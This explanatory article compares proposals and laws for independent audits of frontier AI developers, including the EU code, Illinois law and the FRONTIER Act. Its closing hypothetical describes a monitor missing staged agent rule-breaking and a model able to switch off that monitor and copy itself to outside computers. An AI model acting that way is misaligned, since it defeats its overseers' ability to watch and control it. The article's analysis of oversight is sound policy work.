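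To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. It also calls for credible oversight of auditors and new ways to pay them, but these are two of the hardest questions, and the outline lacks the detail a regulator would need to implement either.

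Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or could sell such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, but their employers could benefit if audits became standard. Other contributors include academics with less to gain, and the paper notes that contributing does not imply agreement with every claim.

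### What assessors and developers propose

Assessors have begun to write rules for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Readers can compare an evaluation with such a standard, although it can't make a developer grant more time. For example, SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, which is much more informative beside a benchmark of 20 business days.

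A shared standard also helps assessors bargain with developers. A developer can easily replace one assessor that insists on publishing the limits of its access, but not if every competent assessor insists on it too. But a newcomer could win business by ignoring the standard, and a voluntary group cannot stop that newcomer from calling itself an evaluator.

Governments have moved in the same direction without creating an accreditation scheme. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes that works on the science of evaluation. Its ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Shared methods would help a licensing body judge applicants, but someone would still have to license them.

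The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the leading developers that belong to the group. It presents outside assessments as a complement to the companies' own, used "where appropriate" to confirm a claim or supply missing expertise. That lets a company decide when an assessment is appropriate, so it could skip the one most likely to embarrass it.

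Some developers have since accepted that governments should make audits compulsory. Anthropic supported the law that Illinois passed in July 2026, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI backed compulsory outside audits but not everything in the federal bill that would require them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the Illinois law would make private auditors reach highly subjective conclusions.

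In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before deployment. A permanent body could build expertise and treat all companies alike. But if the companies set its budget and rules, they could collectively keep the standards low, even though no single company could dismiss the assessor.

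### The rules so far

The EU's Code of Practice has the most developed rule outside the United States. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. The code uses that term for large-scale risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

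Under the code, a developer may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through a full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

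The first exception avoids wasting scarce experts' time on a full reassessment after a trivial update, and the second avoids imposing a requirement that nobody can meet. But under the first, a developer can use its own tests to establish that its new model is as safe as the old one, so an error in those tests could also prevent the outside assessment that might have caught it. The second gives developers little reason to help new assessors get started, since a shortage of assessors excuses them from the requirement.

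Illinois is the first American state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers. The law covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It takes effect in January 2027, and audits start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Senate text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to be competent and to have worked with experts in frontier-model safety, but it does not create a licence for them, and each company picks its own auditor.

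Other states have focused first on the assessors. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for assessors, while AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering audits. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that the sponsors amended the two bills in June to work together. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license assessors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, lists all three measures as enacted. As the article describes them, none requires a developer to hire an assessor.

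The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would combine both approaches. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and over $50 million in revenue over three years would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer with at least $10 billion in spending and over $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess the company continuously, including models it uses only internally, and report at least every six months.

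Two House committees received the bill on 23 July, and it had not advanced by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear what they will do about AI, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If passed, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law among the bill's targets.

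The only federal measure so far is a pledge, an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent "external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to make sure staff fix any problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

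The companies have since added dates to the accord. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline. But the auditors are due before the control standards, so at first they may have to judge each company's controls without a common standard.

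The table compares the rules, with the FRONTIER Act column covering only the largest developers.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties | Binding, with audits from 2028 | A bill | Voluntary |
| Who decides that an assessor is qualified | The developer, using the code's criteria | The developer, using the law's criteria | The Commerce Department, by licence | Not specified |
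| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer |
| Limits on payment | The evaluator must be independent | No financial interest in each other; the fee can't depend on the result | The department's rules on conflicts of interest | Not specified |
| What the assessor may see | Whatever is adequate for the evaluation | All materials reasonably necessary | Unredacted records, systems and staff, as reasonably necessary | Not specified |
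| Who may redact | The evaluator controls its own publication, within confidentiality terms | The developer, giving reasons | The developer, giving reasons; officials can review the cuts | No public report required |
| What follows a bad finding | The developer must weigh it when judging the risk | The attorney general can sue over a breach | A repair plan, the assessor's opinion of it and, in an emergency, a possible ban | The board committee must see to repairs |

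Small differences in wording could matter a lot. The Illinois auditor has a right to "materials", which certainly includes documents but might not include an interview with the engineer who wrote them. The federal bill expressly adds access to staff and systems. For the yearly audits, both allow the developer to restrict note-taking and to require that auditors read documents on its premises. The federal bill is stricter about limits on an IVO, requiring them to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect secrets.

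Redaction is the biggest weakness of the Illinois law. The developer redacts the report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper (2026) found no provision explicitly giving any state body a right to the full version. The attorney general would therefore have to spot a breach in a document that the suspected company had edited. Under the federal bill, officials could demand an IVO's unredacted report and its supporting material.

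The penalties also differ. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue. The federal bill allows fines of $1 million a day for each continuing violation. One violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or about 22% of the average yearly revenue of the smallest developer that would need an IVO.

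### Keeping a promise and promising enough

An assessor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework or judge whether the framework was good enough. The first task, a compliance review, is much easier. If the framework requires a test for biological risk before each release, the assessor needs the date of the test, the date of the release and evidence that the records are genuine.

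Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the federal bill does not require contemporaneous records (those made when the events happened). This is a serious gap for compliance reviews. Suppose a manager decides in March that a model is safe, and staff write up the reasons in June because an auditor is coming. The auditor can check whether the reasons are sensible but not whether they influenced the decision.

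Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks commit companies to very little, so even a perfect compliance review can give false comfort. A company that promised only to consider delaying a dangerous model would pass a review even if it had considered the delay only briefly. Reviews could also encourage companies to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to break. Several leading developers had weakened their commitments before any of them faced a compulsory audit.

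The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem in two ways. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't reduce its promises to nothing. IVOs would also judge whether the framework and the company's actual practices are adequate. The bill considers them adequate if the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. As a rough formula, the test is

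probability of benefits × their size > probability of catastrophe × its size

Nobody can yet measure the third term well enough. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $2 billion a year and its only danger is an accident that would cause $1 trillion in damage. If the yearly probability of the accident is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. If it is one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Two competent assessors could disagree by that much, so TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements is partly justified here. The complaint applies much less to a compliance review, which is mostly about what the company did.

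### Who should pay

Under all these rules the developer chooses its assessor, and under most of them it will presumably pay the assessor too. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, which stops the crudest form of pressure, but a company can still hire a different assessor the next year. That was enough to corrupt pollution audits in Gujarat.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into jointly. They note that philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far but is too unpredictable to support a growing profession. They want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the initial capital.

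Pooling developers' payments weakens any one developer's threat to withdraw funding. A dissatisfied developer can take away all the income of an assessor paid only by that developer, but leaving a fund with five equal contributors would remove only a fifth of the money. However, all five may dislike the same strict assessor, and a fund started by their own industry group would struggle to resist them. A pool would protect independence better if outsiders controlled the spending and members could not leave at will.

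A compulsory levy would solve both problems. The FRONTIER Act already has the under secretary collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could raise those fees, use them to pay assessors and let the department assign an assessor to each company. But this would also give more power to the government, which has its own interests in AI and which critics already suspect of influencing its testing centre.

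### Too few assessors and too little science

A law can require audits before enough auditors have been trained to do them. If six developers had to hire IVOs, the FRONTIER Act would require at least 12 reports a year. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took four people 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks. Twelve such studies would occupy about a dozen people full time. But METR studied one question, and an IVO would have to cover the company's framework, governance, monitoring and repairs. If that took ten times the work, the country would need about 120 full-time auditors, and many people with the right skills now work for the developers.

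To allow for a shortage, the bill doesn't require the largest developers to hire an IVO until a year after the department licenses the first one able to take a client. If nobody qualifies, the requirement never takes effect. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole, so a general auditor could bring in biologists or hackers without employing them. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

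The science of testing AI sets a harder limit on assessors. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results get noisier as assessors move from a single model to a whole system and then to groups of agents. That is a problem for Brundage and colleagues, who want assessors to examine entire companies because the important risks are there. But assessors can use records and interviews to answer some company-wide questions, such as who can switch off the monitoring.

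The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. It warns that tests that measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously difficult to construct, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A licence could make these problems worse if readers took it to mean that the assessor's methods were reliable. The organisation's earlier warning that bad schemes may protect companies more than people applies most strongly when a company can advertise a licensed assessor's approval.

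Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, thinks competition will improve their methods. Fathom (2026) praises the FRONTIER Act for letting competing IVOs choose their tests and letting the government revoke the licence of one whose work fails in practice. This is sensible because any test written into law would soon be out of date. But catastrophes are rare, and an assessor that wrongly approved a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing one would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. In the meantime it could attract clients by being lenient. The under secretary can order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, and regular use of that power would expose bad assessors sooner.

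More access doesn't remove these problems, because an assessor who may read everything still has to know what to look for and persuade people who cannot see the same records. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the access an evaluator gets shapes its entire method. Both the Illinois law and the federal bill therefore require the report to describe the methods and the information reviewed. The federal bill also requires the report to disclose any important limit on the IVO's access, so readers can at least tell whether an assessor found nothing or could not look.

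### Who has to prove what

A developer in the United States can normally release a model unless somebody shows that it is too dangerous, and audits can leave that rule in place. The public, or an official acting for it, must then prove the danger with evidence that the developer controls, and the developer can keep selling the model until the dispute is settled. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to show that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers.

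Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. An IVO could recommend repairs at any time, but the developer would only have to describe what it has done or intends to do about them, though regulations could make some repairs compulsory. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

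There is good reason to put some of the burden on the government. Anthropic complained that the June 2026 order against its Fable and Mythos models gave no specific details of the danger. Under the bill, the secretary would have to give reasons for an order, set conditions for lifting it and defend it in court. Those protections would matter most to a company that had displeased an administration.

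Reversing the burden completely would also cause trouble. If developers needed an assessor to certify a model as safe before release, an honest assessor might never be able to certify one, since even the UK's AI Security Institute thinks the science is too young for that. The EU code is more workable. It requires the developer to explain before release why the risks are acceptable and to send its reasoning to the AI Office. The developer still judges its own case at first, but it is responsible for any gap in its argument, and officials don't have to discover the danger themselves.

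### One assessor under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose Congress had passed the bill as introduced, and an invented nonprofit called Larkfield wanted to become an IVO.

**Accreditation.** Larkfield sends the under secretary a plan that describes its tests, how it will check repairs and update its methods, and who will do the work. It also discloses that a tenth of its income comes from a foundation controlled by a developer's co-founder. The under secretary may license only applicants that have demonstrated their independence from the AI industry, so Larkfield gives up the foundation's grant. It then gets its licence, and a developer hires it.

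**Access.** Larkfield asks for the records of the software that monitors the developer's internal agents, and for interviews with the engineers who run it. The developer agrees but lets Larkfield read the records only at the developer's offices. The bill allows this restriction if it is narrowly tailored to protect secrets. The developer refuses to show the records of one research team. If those records are reasonably necessary for the assessment, the refusal could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. Either way, Larkfield must describe the limit in its report.

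Larkfield stages 50 attempts by agents to break the rules, and the monitor misses 14 (28%). Larkfield sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the findings before the under secretary sees them.

| Deadline after the developer receives the report | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 14 days | The developer tells Larkfield what repairs it has made or plans to make |
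| 7 days after that reply | Larkfield gives its signed opinion on whether the repairs are adequate |
| 30 days | The developer sends the under secretary its own account, including Larkfield's opinion |
| 30 days | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

The developer plans to repair the monitor within six months, which Larkfield considers too slow. In the public copy, the developer blacks out the 28% figure, saying it would reveal a weakness in its security. The developer has to describe and justify the redaction, so readers know that a test result is missing. A state attorney general who has opted into the scheme asks for a review, and the under secretary has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper. The bill gives neither Larkfield nor the public a right to request a review.

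**Appeal.** Three months later, Larkfield finds that a new model can use the same weakness to switch off the monitor and copy itself to outside computers. It concludes that a catastrophe could be imminent, so it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary suspends the model under a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer asks for an expedited hearing, loses, and takes the case to the federal district court in Washington.

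The under secretary also considers revoking Larkfield's licence, because a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected. Larkfield can keep the licence if it shows that it reported the weakness and recommended adequate repairs, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them. Its first report and its signed opinion are good evidence of all three. If it lost the licence anyway, it would have to challenge the decision under ordinary administrative law, because the bill's expedited hearing is only for developers. The developer can also choose a different IVO when Larkfield's contract ends, unless the department's regulations forbid it.
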